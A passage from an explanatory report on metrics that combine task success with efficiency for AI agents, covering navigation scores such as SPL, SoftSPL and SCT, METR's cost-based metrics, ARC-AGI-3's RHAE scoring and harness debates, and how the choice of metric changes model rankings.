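Agent A leads until k reaches about 1.8, Agent B leads from there to about 2.7, and Agent C leads above that. The agents behave the same in every column, so the ranking changes only with the value judgment about how heavily to penalize extra actions. ARC-AGI-3 squares its efficiency ratio, which corresponds to k = 2.

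Unless k is 0 or 1, evaluators need the efficiency of each task, because they have to raise each one to the power k before averaging. An agent with efficiencies of 1 and 1/3 on two solved tasks averages 0.67. Squaring that average gives 0.44, while squaring each efficiency first gives an average of 0.56.

Designers can also set the exchange rate with a weighted average. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CarryOn*, test software that selects which parts of an agent's history the model sees at each step. They compare it with a baseline that shows the model everything:

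discounted success = success rate ÷ (1 + cost relative to the baseline)

joint score = 0.8 × success rate + 0.2 × discounted success

Relative resource use weights tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and calls to the model equally, and includes failed tasks. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks that span several apps, the software raised the success rate of Qwen3.8-27B from 65.5% to 84.5% and its joint score from 58.9 to 73.1. But it used about 2.1 times the baseline's resources per task, so its discounted success was about 27, compared with 33 for the baseline. The joint score gives success a weight of 0.8. With a weight below about 0.22, the baseline would have the higher joint score. Averaged over all nine combinations of model and benchmark in the paper, the software has the highest joint score at every weight.

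### Known faults of SPL and attempts to fix them

*ObjectNav Revisited* (Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2020) lists four problems with SPL. Two come from scoring success as 1 or 0. Near misses earn nothing, as under any strict score, and the sharp boundary adds random variation. Suppose an agent follows nearly the same efficient path in 100 episodes, but because of small motor errors it stops inside the goal area only half of the time. If its path efficiency is 0.9, each episode scores either 0.9 or 0. The expected SPL is 0.45, but the result of a 100-episode test could easily fall anywhere between 0.36 and 0.54. Narrowing that range to within 0.02 of the expected value would take about 1,900 episodes.

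Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, proposed SoftSPL to deal with both problems. It replaces success with the share of the starting distance that the agent has covered:

SoftSPL = average over all episodes of (1 − final distance ÷ starting distance) × (shortest length ÷ the larger of shortest length and actual length)

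The agents in the study receive no position signal and must stop within 0.2 meters of a given point. The "classic" agent builds a map and plans a route on it. The learned agent estimates its own movement from what its camera sees. A third agent has no explicit way of tracking its position.

| Movement | Agent | Success | SPL | SoftSPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Classic | **70.8%** | 0.478 | 0.584 |
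| Exact | Learned | 53.5% | **0.508** | **0.813** |
| Exact | No position tracking | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 |
| Noisy | Classic | **70.0%** | **0.267** | 0.301 |
| Noisy | Learned, retrained | 6.0% | 0.047 | **0.576** |

SoftSPL shows that the agent without position tracking usually heads the right way but stops in the wrong place, which can't be seen from SPL. But SoftSPL would be a poor headline score for anyone who needs the robot to arrive, because with noisy movement it scores an agent that succeeds in 6% of episodes well above one that succeeds in 70%. The classic agent loses so much because it takes indirect routes, partly as a result of making a random move about one time in ten. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) suggests using SPL to judge how well an agent tracks its position and SoftSPL to judge how well it chooses its route.

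Another flaw in SoftSPL is that it rewards inefficiency when an agent ends up farther from the goal than it started. The agent's progress is then negative, and multiplying it by a low efficiency brings the score closer to zero. An agent that ends 50% farther away scores −0.5 if its path is as long as the shortest route to the goal, and −0.25 if its path is twice that length.

For tasks with several goals, *SGoLAM* (2021) replaces success with the share of goals found and adjusts the reference length to match. An agent that finds two of three objects without a detour scores 0.67 on this measure but zero on SPL.

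The third problem on the list is that turning in place doesn't lower the score. The object-navigation metric SAE was meant to fix this by counting actions, but that makes the score depend on the robot's set of actions. An agent that turns 10 degrees at a time needs three times as many actions to rotate by the same angle as one that turns 30 degrees at a time.

Yokoyama, Ha and Batra (2021), in *Success Weighted by Completion Time*, measure time instead:

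SCT = average over all episodes of success × (fastest possible time ÷ the larger of fastest possible time and actual time)

The fastest route may not be the shortest. The shortest route passes close to the corner and may force the robot to stop and turn, so a robot that can steer while moving saves time by taking a wide curve. A route-planning program estimates the fastest time from the building's layout, the robot's top speeds and the direction it faces at the start.

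In six runs each in a real apartment, a robot that can steer while moving took 48 seconds on average, while one with the same top speeds that has to stop to turn took 74. The slower robot scored slightly higher on Success weighted by Path Length (SPL), 91 to 89 out of 100, because its path was about 14 centimeters shorter. The faster robot scored higher on Success weighted by Completion Time (SCT), 57 to 37. In simulation, the two scores also disagreed on only the episodes that every agent had solved, so different success rates do not explain the disagreement.

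However, SCT compared both robots' times with the fastest time for a robot that can steer while moving. A robot that has to stop to turn can't reach that time on a winding route, however well it chooses its moves. SCT therefore measured the advantage of better steering as well as the agent's skill.

The fourth problem is that SPL isn't comparable between short and long tasks, because the same detour lowers the score less on a longer route. Batra and colleagues therefore advise against comparing SPL across datasets with very different route lengths. They still recommend SPL for object navigation until the field agrees on a replacement.

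### Choosing the reference length

The shortest route is an unfair reference for a search, as the example of the lipstick in the drawers showed. In object navigation, the reference is usually the shortest path to the nearest suitable object. An agent that starts near one chair but finds another at the far end of the house succeeds but gets a low SPL, even if the nearer chair was out of view or behind a closed door.

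*STOPWATCH* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reference path that includes the search. An expert program explores the same building from the same starting point, moving to the edge of the area it has seen until it finds the object. The length of its path replaces the shortest path length in the SPL formula. The table shows three of the six systems the paper compares on a benchmark with kinds of objects that were not goals in training.

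| System | Success | SPL, shortest path | SPL, exploring expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| STOPWATCH | **69.6%** | **36.5** | **50.7** |
| LightNav-0 | 60.8% | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| VLFM | 52.8% | 30.2 | 39.8 |

The new reference raises every score, which makes the scores easier to interpret. The best system's SPL of 36.5 is low in large part because searching adds distance, so it overstates how badly the system wanders. The six systems rank in the same order under both versions of SPL on all three benchmarks where Liu and colleagues report both. LightNav-0 leads VLFM on success but trails it on both versions of SPL, so including efficiency changed the ranking on this benchmark and the choice of reference did not.

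An exploring expert has drawbacks too. Its path depends on its programming, and because of the cap, an agent that searches better than the expert gets no extra credit. Liu and colleagues use the success rate for their main comparison and report path efficiency only in an appendix.

Long web tasks may have no reference step count to compare an agent against. *Odysseys* (2026) divides each task's rubric score by the number of steps the agent took and averages the results, because nobody knows the smallest number of steps each task requires. This avoids a questionable reference but favors quick, partial work. An agent that meets 20% of a task's criteria in 5 steps and then stops scores 0.040 per step, while one that meets all of them in 93 steps scores 0.011. Tasks that need few steps also dominate the average.

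### Charging for failed attempts

SPL treats all failures alike, including the actions spent on them. An agent that fails after three steps and one that fails after 300 both get zero. Abhyankar, Qi and Zhang (2025), in *OSWorld-Human*, add a penalty for slow failures to a joint score for desktop tasks:

weighted efficiency score = average of (success × human steps ÷ agent steps) × (1 − average steps on failed tasks ÷ step limit)

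Two graduate students produced the human step counts by working out the fewest steps a person would need for each of 369 tasks. The table shows four of the 16 agents.

| Agent | Step limit | Success | Weighted efficiency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent S2 with Gemini 2.5 | 50 | **41.4%** | **15.6%** |
| InfantAgent | 50 | 35.0% | 8.4% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 50 | 23.7% | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with screenshots and screen descriptions | 15 | 10.9% | 8.5% |

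GPT-4o scores slightly higher than InfantAgent although it succeeds less than a third as often. Unless GPT-4o regularly needed fewer steps than a person, its failed episodes must have lasted only about three steps on average. The penalty therefore rewards agents for giving up early, which SPL does not do. Abhyankar and colleagues intended to favor agents that fail quickly, and a user waiting for the result may agree. But a penalty that multiplies the whole score also reduces the credit for tasks the agent solved.

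The penalty also depends on each agent's own step limit. If failed episodes average 12 steps, the multiplier is 0.20 with a limit of 15 and 0.76 with a limit of 50. Abhyankar and colleagues consider this the fairest choice because a higher limit lets an agent run longer. However, developers can improve the score of an agent that stops on its own just by raising its limit.

The paper's headline finding is that the best agents take 2.7 to 4.3 times as many steps as necessary. These figures appear to come from dividing the success rate (41.4) by this score, which is 15.6 or 9.6 depending on how steps are counted. The score also penalizes failed tasks, so the figures overstate how many extra steps agents took on the tasks they solved.

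### METR's classification of ability metrics

A joint score summarizes one run per task at whatever effort the agent happened to use. Many agents can solve more tasks if they spend more, so their ranking can also depend on the budget. In July 2026, METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, published a classification of metrics based on the curve of an agent's score against its expenditure. Expenditure can be money, tokens or time. Three of its categories cover most of the scores discussed so far:

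- Score at fixed expenditure is how well the agent does with a given budget. Most benchmarks report this, including any strict success rate with a step limit.
- Expenditure at fixed score is how much the agent has to spend to reach a given score. It has no finite value if the agent can't reach that score.
- Expenditure-adjusted score is the value of the result after taking its cost into account, with the agent spending whatever amount gives the best balance.

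Suppose two agents can each run at $1 or $3 per task. An agent's net value is its success rate multiplied by the worth of a finished task, minus the cost per task, at whichever setting makes this figure higher.

| Agent | Success at $1 | Success at $3 | Net value if a finished task is worth $5 | Net value if it is worth $20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | **60%** | 70% | **$2.00** | $11.00 |
| L | 50% | **80%** | $1.50 | **$13.00** |

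Agent K leads with a budget of $1 and Agent L with a budget of $3. Agent K reaches 60% for less money, but only Agent L can reach 80%. Agent K has the higher net value for low-value tasks, and Agent L for high-value ones.

Net value makes the user's priorities explicit, because someone has to say what a finished task is worth. The exponent in a joint score reflects a similar judgment, but less visibly. Net value also subtracts the cost of failed attempts separately, so they don't reduce the credit for solved tasks. The simple version above assumes that every percentage point of success is worth the same. METR points out that going from 95% to 100% can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because a user can stop checking the results.

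METR also compares agents with people. One of its metrics divides the human cost of reaching a given score by the agent's cost of reaching it. Path efficiency with a human reference length is the same ratio measured in actions: the number a person takes to solve the task divided by the number the agent takes.

METR generally doesn't recommend one metric over another. When scores barely change with spending, it considers the plain score sufficient. It also notes that agents and people plan differently for a day's work than for a week's, and that they should ideally know their budget and the scoring rule. An agent that doesn't know extra actions lower its score has no reason to avoid them, so a low joint score may reflect its instructions more than its ability.

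### Cost per success

Another common way to combine the two quantities is to divide total cost by the number of solved tasks, as in the earlier figures for actions per success on phone tasks. For a single task, the version METR describes is:

expected cost of a success = cost of one attempt ÷ probability of success

If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds a quarter of the time, a user should expect to pay $4 per success. *Toward Formalizing LLM-Based Agent Designs through Structural Context Modeling* (2026) uses similar measures for waiting time and token use, called Time-to-Success and Token-to-Success.

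Like predictions from pass^k, this interpretation assumes that attempts are independent. It also assumes that the user can tell when an attempt has succeeded. It does not hold for an agent that always fails the same tasks, as GPT-6.1 Sol did in the simulated bank, because paying for another attempt would probably not help. This is hard to see in an average over the whole benchmark, because the easy tasks make success look affordable on every task.

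Cost per success also doesn't measure how many tasks an agent can finish. In the example above, Agent K costs $1.67 per success at its cheaper setting, and Agent L costs $3.75 at its more expensive one. But Agent L is the better choice if a finished task is worth $20, because the tasks Agent K leaves unfinished are worth more than the money it saves.

The history-selection software shows both patterns. On AppWorld, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate by 19 percentage points over the baseline, but each success used 63% more resources. On the office benchmark, the same model solved 66.3% of tasks with or without the software, but the software cut the resources used per success by more than half. The office result is an improvement for any user, while the AppWorld result is an improvement only if the extra solved tasks are worth the added resources.

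### Actions, tokens, time or money

The unit used to measure efficiency can change a ranking as much as the formula does. Actions are easy to count, and the count doesn't depend on the speed of the computer or the price of the model. But designers have to decide what one action is. Abhyankar and colleagues counted the human steps both as single actions and as groups of actions that a person could perform without looking at the screen again, such as clicking on a field, typing and pressing Enter. Spreadsheet tasks needed an average of 13.2 single actions but only 4.5 groups. Using groups as the reference lowered the best agent's score from 15.6% to 9.6% for the same runs.

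Actions can also differ greatly in how long they take. Agent S2 and another desktop agent, GTA1, both completed a task that involved creating a restricted user account. They took 50 and 54 steps, so an action count would rate them as nearly equal, but GTA1 took almost twice as long because at each step it generated several possible plans and then had a model choose among them.

Later steps also usually take more computation than earlier ones, because many agents send the model the history of the whole run at every step. Abhyankar and colleagues found that late steps could take three times as long as early ones. If the computation for a step grew in proportion to its position in the run, 20 steps would need almost four times as much as 10 (210 units compared with 55). In a score based on actions, the longer run would count as only twice as much.

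Token counts reflect the growing history but not the price of the model. In *Shortening agent skills leaves LLM agent cost unchanged* (2026), a large model used about 42,000 to 44,000 tokens per task, fewer than a small one. At the small model's price per token, it would have cost as little as the small model, about $0.006 to $0.007 per task, but it actually cost $0.035 to $0.041. The large model would therefore rank ahead of the small one on tokens but behind it on cost. It also succeeded more often, so a user would still have to decide whether the extra successes justified the price.

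Money is the most useful unit for a buyer, but prices change, so a ranking based on them can go out of date even if the agents don't change. Time matters most to someone waiting for an answer. According to *Odysseys*, Claude Opus 4.6 takes roughly 30 minutes for 100 steps on the web, longer than most people would wait. But time also depends on the hardware and on how busy the provider's servers are.

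Whatever the unit, evaluators have to decide which costs to include. METR argues for including all of them, such as the cost of running an experiment that the agent requests. The token counts for the history-selection software exclude the small local model that does the selecting, and the paper treats several competing methods the same way. This is consistent within the comparison, but a buyer would also have to pay for the computer that runs the local model.

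## ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark with action efficiency as its headline score

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small video games released in March 2026 by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs benchmarks and prize competitions. Its headline score depends on both which levels an AI system completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. The formula is modeled on SPL, the robot-navigation score.

The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 colored cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo its last action or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so quick reactions don't help. The player gets no instructions and has to work out what the actions do, what the goal is and how to reach it. Each game has at least six levels, which the player completes in order. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine what the player learned in earlier ones. The foundation published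 25 games and keeps the other 110 private so that developers can't prepare for them.

### Why the foundation scores efficiency

The score follows from François Chollet's 2019 proposal to define intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. Chollet is one of the foundation's founders. By this definition, a system that finishes a game after thousands of blind attempts is less intelligent than a person who understands it after twenty moves, even though both finish it.

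Efficiency could be measured in several resources, including data, time, computation and risk. The technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, uses the number of actions to represent them all. Every action gives the player new information about the game and exposes it to possible harm, so a low count means the player learned from little data and took few risks. Action counts can also be compared directly between people and machines. But they don't measure computation, because an agent can think for hours between two moves without lowering its score.

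The winning entry in a preview competition in the summer of 2025 explored in the way the foundation wanted to penalize. It used a neural network to predict which actions would change the screen, then tried as many of those as possible in the hope of hitting on a solution. In effect, it aimed for a high state-change share. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58%.

### How the score works

The foundation calls its score Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE, pronounced "ray"). The calculation has six steps:

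1. **Count the actions.** Every move the agent submits to the game counts, but reasoning and tool calls outside the game don't. Lehmann, Aioanei and Vahdati (2026), in *Tycho*, a study of an agent for these games, add that restarting a level costs one action. Moves from failed attempts at a level also stay in its count.
2. **Find the human baseline.** About ten members of the public play each game without having seen it before. For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by their number of actions and takes the one in the middle. If two people share the middle, it takes the slower one, so the baseline is third place out of four or five.
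3. **Square the ratio.** The level score is (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)². If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 100 scores 1%. A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.
4. **Cap the level score at 115%.** An agent reaches the cap by using about 7% fewer actions than the baseline.
5. **Average the levels, weighted by level number.** In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the first level counts for 1/21 of the game and the last for 6/21.
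6. **Limit the result to the weighted share of levels completed.** An agent that completes four of six levels can score at most 10/21, or 47.6%. It can make up for a slow level by playing another one quickly, but it can't make up for an unfinished level.

The benchmark score is the average over all games. The technical report's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow level scores of up to 132%. But the report's text and ARC Prize's current rules both give a maximum of 115%, and later papers cap the squared score.

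Scoring each level separately prevents long levels from dominating the total score. In one game, people need fewer than 5 actions for the first level and about 50 for the sixth. If the foundation pooled actions across levels, five wasted actions on the sixth level would count for more than everything an agent did on the first.

### A reversal in a six-level game

Suppose Agent P completes all six levels of a game but uses twice as many actions as the human baseline on each. Agent Q matches the baseline on the first three levels but never completes the fourth.

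| | Agent P | Agent Q |
|---|---|---|
| Levels completed | **6 of 6** | 3 of 6 |
| Weighted share of levels completed | **100%** | 28.6% |
| Score without squaring | **50%** | 28.6% |
| RHAE | 25% | **28.6%** |

Agent Q scores higher on RHAE although it never finished the game. Squaring causes the reversal because it cuts Agent P's credit from half to a quarter and leaves Agent Q's unchanged. Agent P would score higher if it used fewer than about 1.87 times as many actions as the human (the square root of 21 ÷ 6).

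The two agents lose their points for opposite reasons. When no level score exceeds 100%, the loss has two parts:

points lost = weight of unfinished levels + weight of finished levels × average shortfall on them

Agent P loses 75 points, all because of extra actions, while Agent Q loses 71.4 points, all because of unfinished levels. Their scores differ by less than four points, but a developer would have to fix a different problem in each agent.

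A cost-saving rule can turn the first kind of loss into the second. The foundation stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level, so the agent also loses the levels that follow. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the effect on scores as negligible because a level completed at that pace earns only 4%, but this leaves out the later levels. Suppose an agent needs six times the human number of actions on the first level, then plays the other five at human pace. It would score 95% without the rule and zero with it.

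### The April 2026 revision

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best human player and the cap was 100%, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained. ARC Prize changed both in April 2026, after developers had submitted nearly a million scorecards on the public games. Its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes.

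The baseline depended too much on luck. On at least one level, players had to make an early choice without enough information, and the wrong choice ruled out the shortest solution. A player who chose wrong could not match a very fast human run, however well they played afterward. The median player is a less extreme reference.

The old cap also made a perfect score too hard to reach. Suppose a player needs twice the baseline number of actions on the first of six levels and easily beats the baseline on the other five. This player scored 96.4% under the old cap but scores 100% under the new one, because the extra credit from the later levels makes up for the points lost on the first.

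The foundation reports that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point for both people and AI. That is a small change on a 100-point scale, but it equals the best score of any frontier model at the time. The new baseline does not change scores on levels that only two or three people completed, because the second-best player on those levels is also the median under the foundation's rule.

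### The critics' case

One complaint is that a low score doesn't show how many levels an agent completed. If each of the 55 private games on the leaderboard had six levels, a model could score 0.5% by completing the first level of six games with as many actions as a human, or the first level of 23 games with twice as many. A reader who sees only the score can't tell which happened, and might assume that the model completed nothing.

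Critics also consider the human standard severe. A typical person would score well below 100%, though the foundation's statement that people can solve 100% of the games is easy to misread as an average person's score. In the published data on the 25 public games, people finished the whole game in 145 of 342 attempts (42%). All ten people who played one game finished it, but only 2 of the 14 who played another did.

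The baseline also has the selection effect of success-only efficiency, because it includes only people who completed the level. On hard levels, it therefore describes the best players. An agent has to match them to get full credit, and squaring removes most of the credit for an agent that doesn't come close.

The foundation claims only that at least two people, and usually five or more, finished each game, which is a narrower claim about human ability than the slogan suggests. It defends squaring the ratio as a deliberate choice because it considers a plain ratio too generous to separate near-human play from much weaker play. In the April revision, it accepted part of the complaint about the baseline.

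The foundation addresses hidden completion by scoring each level separately, so developers can see where an agent falls behind, and by publishing replays. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of two models that had scored 0.43% and 0.18%. According to Lehmann and colleagues, the review found three recurring failures. Models noticed the effect of an action without working out the general rule, mistook a game for a familiar one, or completed a level without learning anything they could use on the next. This approach works well for researchers, who can open the replays, but doesn't help people who see only the leaderboard.

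### From under 1% to 100%

Scores rose quickly during 2026. The table shows results on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game. Every model gets the same short prompt and can carry only its own written notes from turn to turn.

| Month (2026) | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
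| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | **79%** |

The July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reported the November figures in reviews of the two models.

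The harness can affect the score as much as the model does. The foundation originally kept all other harnesses off its official leaderboard because designers can build their knowledge of the games into them. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one game with a harness from Duke University and zero without it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness.

In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objected that the standard harness also withheld ordinary features. One setting keeps the model's reasoning from earlier turns, and the other condenses a long history so that the model can continue. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one public game, where no frontier model on the leaderboard had completed more than the first. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol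 beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that general settings available to every customer are fair, but harnesses made for the benchmark are not.

The foundation now reports results for both kinds of setup. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the model scored from 17.5% to 62.7% on the standard harness, depending on how much reasoning it was set to do, and from 96.7% to 99.9% on a harness that uses OpenAI's own features. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a harness of the second kind.

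These scores don't include the cost of running the agents. The 99.9% result cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. The foundation paid its human players about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one finished.

### Whether efficiency is still a separate signal

With OpenAI's harness and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, the foundation had expected AI to need many more actions than people, even on games it could finish. It now describes a "more binary-like pattern" in which a frontier model, once it understands a game, mostly plays within the human range. Programs that search by brute force still need far more actions.

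If this pattern holds, RHAE and a plain count of completed levels should rank frontier models similarly, because models would lose few points on the levels they finish. Counting actions would still expose brute-force search, but it would add little to comparisons between frontier models.

The foundation argues, correctly, that a completion score would not show how efficiently GPT-6 Astra learned the games. RHAE barely shows it either, because its cap gives the same credit for using 7% fewer actions than a person as for using half as many. The evidence for the model's efficiency comes from the action counts that the foundation published beside the score.

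Lehmann and colleagues' results show how much the cap hides. They had Claude Opus 4.8 play all 25 public games (183 levels) under four policies. The model either reasoned directly, wrote its own program to simulate the game, had the option of asking a second model to write one, or had its program repaired automatically whenever a prediction failed. They then ran two stronger models with the best-scoring policy. The last column compares total actions on the completed levels with the human baseline for those levels.

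| Model and policy | RHAE | Levels completed | Completed levels at the cap | Actions relative to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, no program | 79.1 | 157 | 73% | 70% |
| Opus 4.8, own program | 85.4 | 162 | 82% | 65% |
| Opus 4.8, program on request | 88.5 | 166 | 83% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8, automatic repair | 83.1 | 162 | 77% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, program on request | **100.0** | **183** | 91% | 45% |
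| Opus 5, program on request | **100.0** | **183** | **93%** | **39%** |

Among the four Opus 4.8 policies, automatic repair used the fewest actions relative to people but scored 5.4 points less than the program on request. It completed four fewer levels, and fewer of its completed levels reached the cap. Part of its overall saving must therefore have come from levels already at the cap, where using fewer actions doesn't raise the score. The difference in score could be due to the particular games tested, since the 95% interval runs from −6.7 to 16.4 points. The only clear difference is between the program on request and no program, which scored 9.4 points less (with an interval of 4.0 to 15.8).

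GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 both finished every level and received perfect scores, although Opus 5 used 14.5% fewer actions. GPT-5.6 Sol fell short of the cap on 16 levels and Opus 5 on 12, but their surpluses on other levels made up for the shortfalls, so neither lost points for extra actions.

GPT-5.6 Sol completed one level in 24 actions, against a human baseline of 146, and scored 115%. It would have received the same score for 136 actions.

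An agent can fail every level of a game even if it understands how the pieces move. In one game, Opus 4.8 had a program that accurately reproduced the moves it had seen, but the model spent 314 actions pursuing several wrong goals and completed no levels. Under the automatic-repair policy, the same model completed all eight levels.

### Where a weaker agent lost its points

Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, divides an agent's lost points directly. The agent used Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with downloadable weights, on a single graphics processor. In one run of the public games it completed 143 of 183 levels and scored 59.4%, so it lost 40.6 points:

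| Reason | Points lost |
|---|---|
| Levels it never reached | **20.1** |
| Levels it got stuck on | 9.2 |
| Extra actions on completed levels | 11.3 |

Unfinished levels account for 72% of the lost score. Most of that comes from levels the agent never reached, because it has to complete them in order and later levels carry more weight. In a six-level game, an agent that gets stuck on the third level loses 3 of 21 points for that level and 15 for the three after it. A single misunderstanding can therefore lower the score far more than slow play.

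Extra actions still accounted for more than a quarter of the points this agent lost. It matched or beat the human baseline on 66% of the levels it completed, while GPT-6 Astra beat the baseline on 96% of levels. So the binary pattern is weaker for this agent, and a developer can learn something from its efficiency beyond what the number of completed levels shows.

Banwait blames the unfinished levels on perception, arguing that the agent misreads what it sees and then plans well based on that misreading. The agent changed its stated goal a median of eight times on levels where it got stuck and once on levels it completed. In one game, it declared a level unsolvable after 739 actions and then made 1,240 more.

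This shows that the agent misunderstood the games, but not that faulty perception was the reason. When software described the screen for the model, the score was only about four points higher (63.5%), and each setting was run only once. In a separate test, a model needed far fewer actions when it saw a picture instead of a grid of numbers, but the test covered only one level, with one attempt per format. The division of lost points doesn't depend on whether perception was the cause.

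### The same score on another set of puzzles

*WITNESS* (Ning, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses RHAE to score puzzles in which the agent draws a path across a grid and must discover which paths the rules allow. The test has 17 private games of 20 levels each. Each of 18 models played every game five times, for a total of 85 runs and up to 1,700 levels per model. The human reference is the average number of actions taken by team members who didn't know the rules.

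The headline score covers only the first five levels, most of which teach the rules. Ning and colleagues also calculate RHAE over all 20 levels, and the ranking changes:

| Model | RHAE, first 5 levels | RHAE, all 20 levels | Levels completed | Games finished (of 85) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | **36.4** | 8.3 | **414** | 2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.6 | 9.4 | 405 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | 29.8 | **12.8** | 399 | **10** |
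| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6 | 11.3 | 389 | **10** |

The weights explain much of the change. In a 20-level game, the first five levels carry only 7% of the total weight, while the last five carry 43%. GPT-6 Astra Pro completed slightly fewer levels than Claude Fable 5, but more of them came late in a game. The ten games that GPT-6 Astra Pro finished could account for up to 11.8 of its 12.8 points.

The ranking also depends on the cap and the reference. Without caps, GPT-6 Astra Pro also leads Claude Fable 5 on the first five levels, 224.1 to 156.3. With the shortest solution as the reference instead of human play, Claude Opus 5 narrowly leads Claude Fable 5, 21.2 to 20.9. That gap is too small to mean much, but the other changes are large. The agents' moves are the same in every version.

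Ning and colleagues also tested whether understanding a game is enough to play it efficiently. On eight other games, Claude Opus 5 scored 97.8 over the first five levels when given the written rules, and 63.6 when given general advice of the same length. With the rules, it completed all five levels in all 40 runs. Most of the points it lost with general advice therefore came from not knowing the rules, which fits the foundation's remark about frontier models. The much smaller Qwen3.8-27B scored 9.1 with general advice and only 10.1 with the rules, so it had trouble playing the games even when told how they worked.

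## How often the choice of metric changes the ranking

Comparing complete rankings gives a better idea of how often the choice of metric matters than looking at reversals between individual models, because authors tend to report the striking reversals. In the four benchmarks below, the rankings produced by different metrics range from almost identical to barely related, though four benchmarks are too few to give a general rate.

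### Rank correlation and close competitors

Researchers usually compare two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. They rank the models on each metric and take the difference d between each model's two ranks. For n models without ties:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

The result ranges from 1 for identical orders to −1 for reversed ones.

Two metrics can have a high rank correlation even if they order the top models very differently. Suppose a second metric exactly reverses the top four of 24 models and leaves the other 20 in place. The squared differences in rank add up to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20, so the correlation is 1 − 120 ÷ 13,800, or 0.99. For the top four alone, it would be −1. Adding weak models that come last on both metrics therefore raises the correlation, but doesn't help show which of the top models is best.

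### How to test a reversal

Two models can also trade places by chance. A reversal consists of two claims, that Model A is better on the first metric and that Model B is better on the second, and the evidence has to support both. Evaluators can test them by resampling:

1. Draw tasks at random, with replacement, until the sample has as many tasks as the benchmark. Some tasks will appear more than once and others not at all.
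2. For each task drawn, include every attempt that both models made at it.
3. Calculate A's lead on the first metric and B's lead on the second.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and find the middle 95% of the values for each lead.

If both ranges lie entirely above zero, the reversal is probably real. If only one does, the models differ on that metric and may be equal on the other.

Step 2 matters because attempts at the same task tend to have the same result. Suppose a model attempts 14 tasks three times each and succeeds in 88% of attempts. If the 42 attempts were independent, the standard error (the typical size of a chance error) would be about 5 percentage points. If all three attempts at a task always had the same result, there would be only 14 independent observations, and the standard error would be about 9 points. Resampling individual attempts would therefore make some chance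 differences look real.

Tasks can also be related to one another. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) draws its 97 tasks from 15 industrial cases, so it resamples whole cases with all their records. In its simulations with 15 cases, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 92% of the time, so results from so few groups need some extra caution.

Evaluators also need a stricter standard of evidence if they look for reversals after seeing the results, because 24 models form 276 pairs and some will appear to reverse by chance. Rupawalla corrected for the number of comparisons in the simulated bank, and most differences there were inconclusive even on a single metric.

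### Success and efficiency when booking rides

Han, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *RideWay*, tested 24 models as Chinese-language assistants that book rides for a simulated user. Their joint score, Efficiency Utility, has separate penalties for extra tool calls and extra messages to the user:

efficiency utility = average over all episodes of success × 0.884^(extra tool calls) × 0.783^(extra messages)

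"Extra" tool calls and messages are those beyond the median number that human annotators needed for the same task. A successful episode with two extra tool calls and one extra message scores about 0.61.

The penalties come from 320 human judgments about which of two successful episodes was more efficient. On new pairs, the score agreed with people 79% of the time, but only half the time when the episodes differed in tool calls alone. Some extra calls are useful checks. In one case, the annotator preferred an episode with 28 calls to one with 20, and 18 of the 28 checked travel times between stops.

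On the 14 tasks that Han and colleagues kept for validation, success and utility have a rank correlation of 0.873. The table shows six of the 24 models. The third column is the average score of successful episodes (utility divided by success rate).

| Model | Success | Efficiency on solved tasks | Efficiency utility (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88.1% | 0.80 | **0.705** (0.57–0.83) |
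| Qwen 3.7 Max | **92.9%** | 0.71 | 0.661 (0.56–0.77) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 73.8% | **0.85** | 0.628 (0.48–0.77) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.1% | 0.69 | 0.606 (0.50–0.71) |
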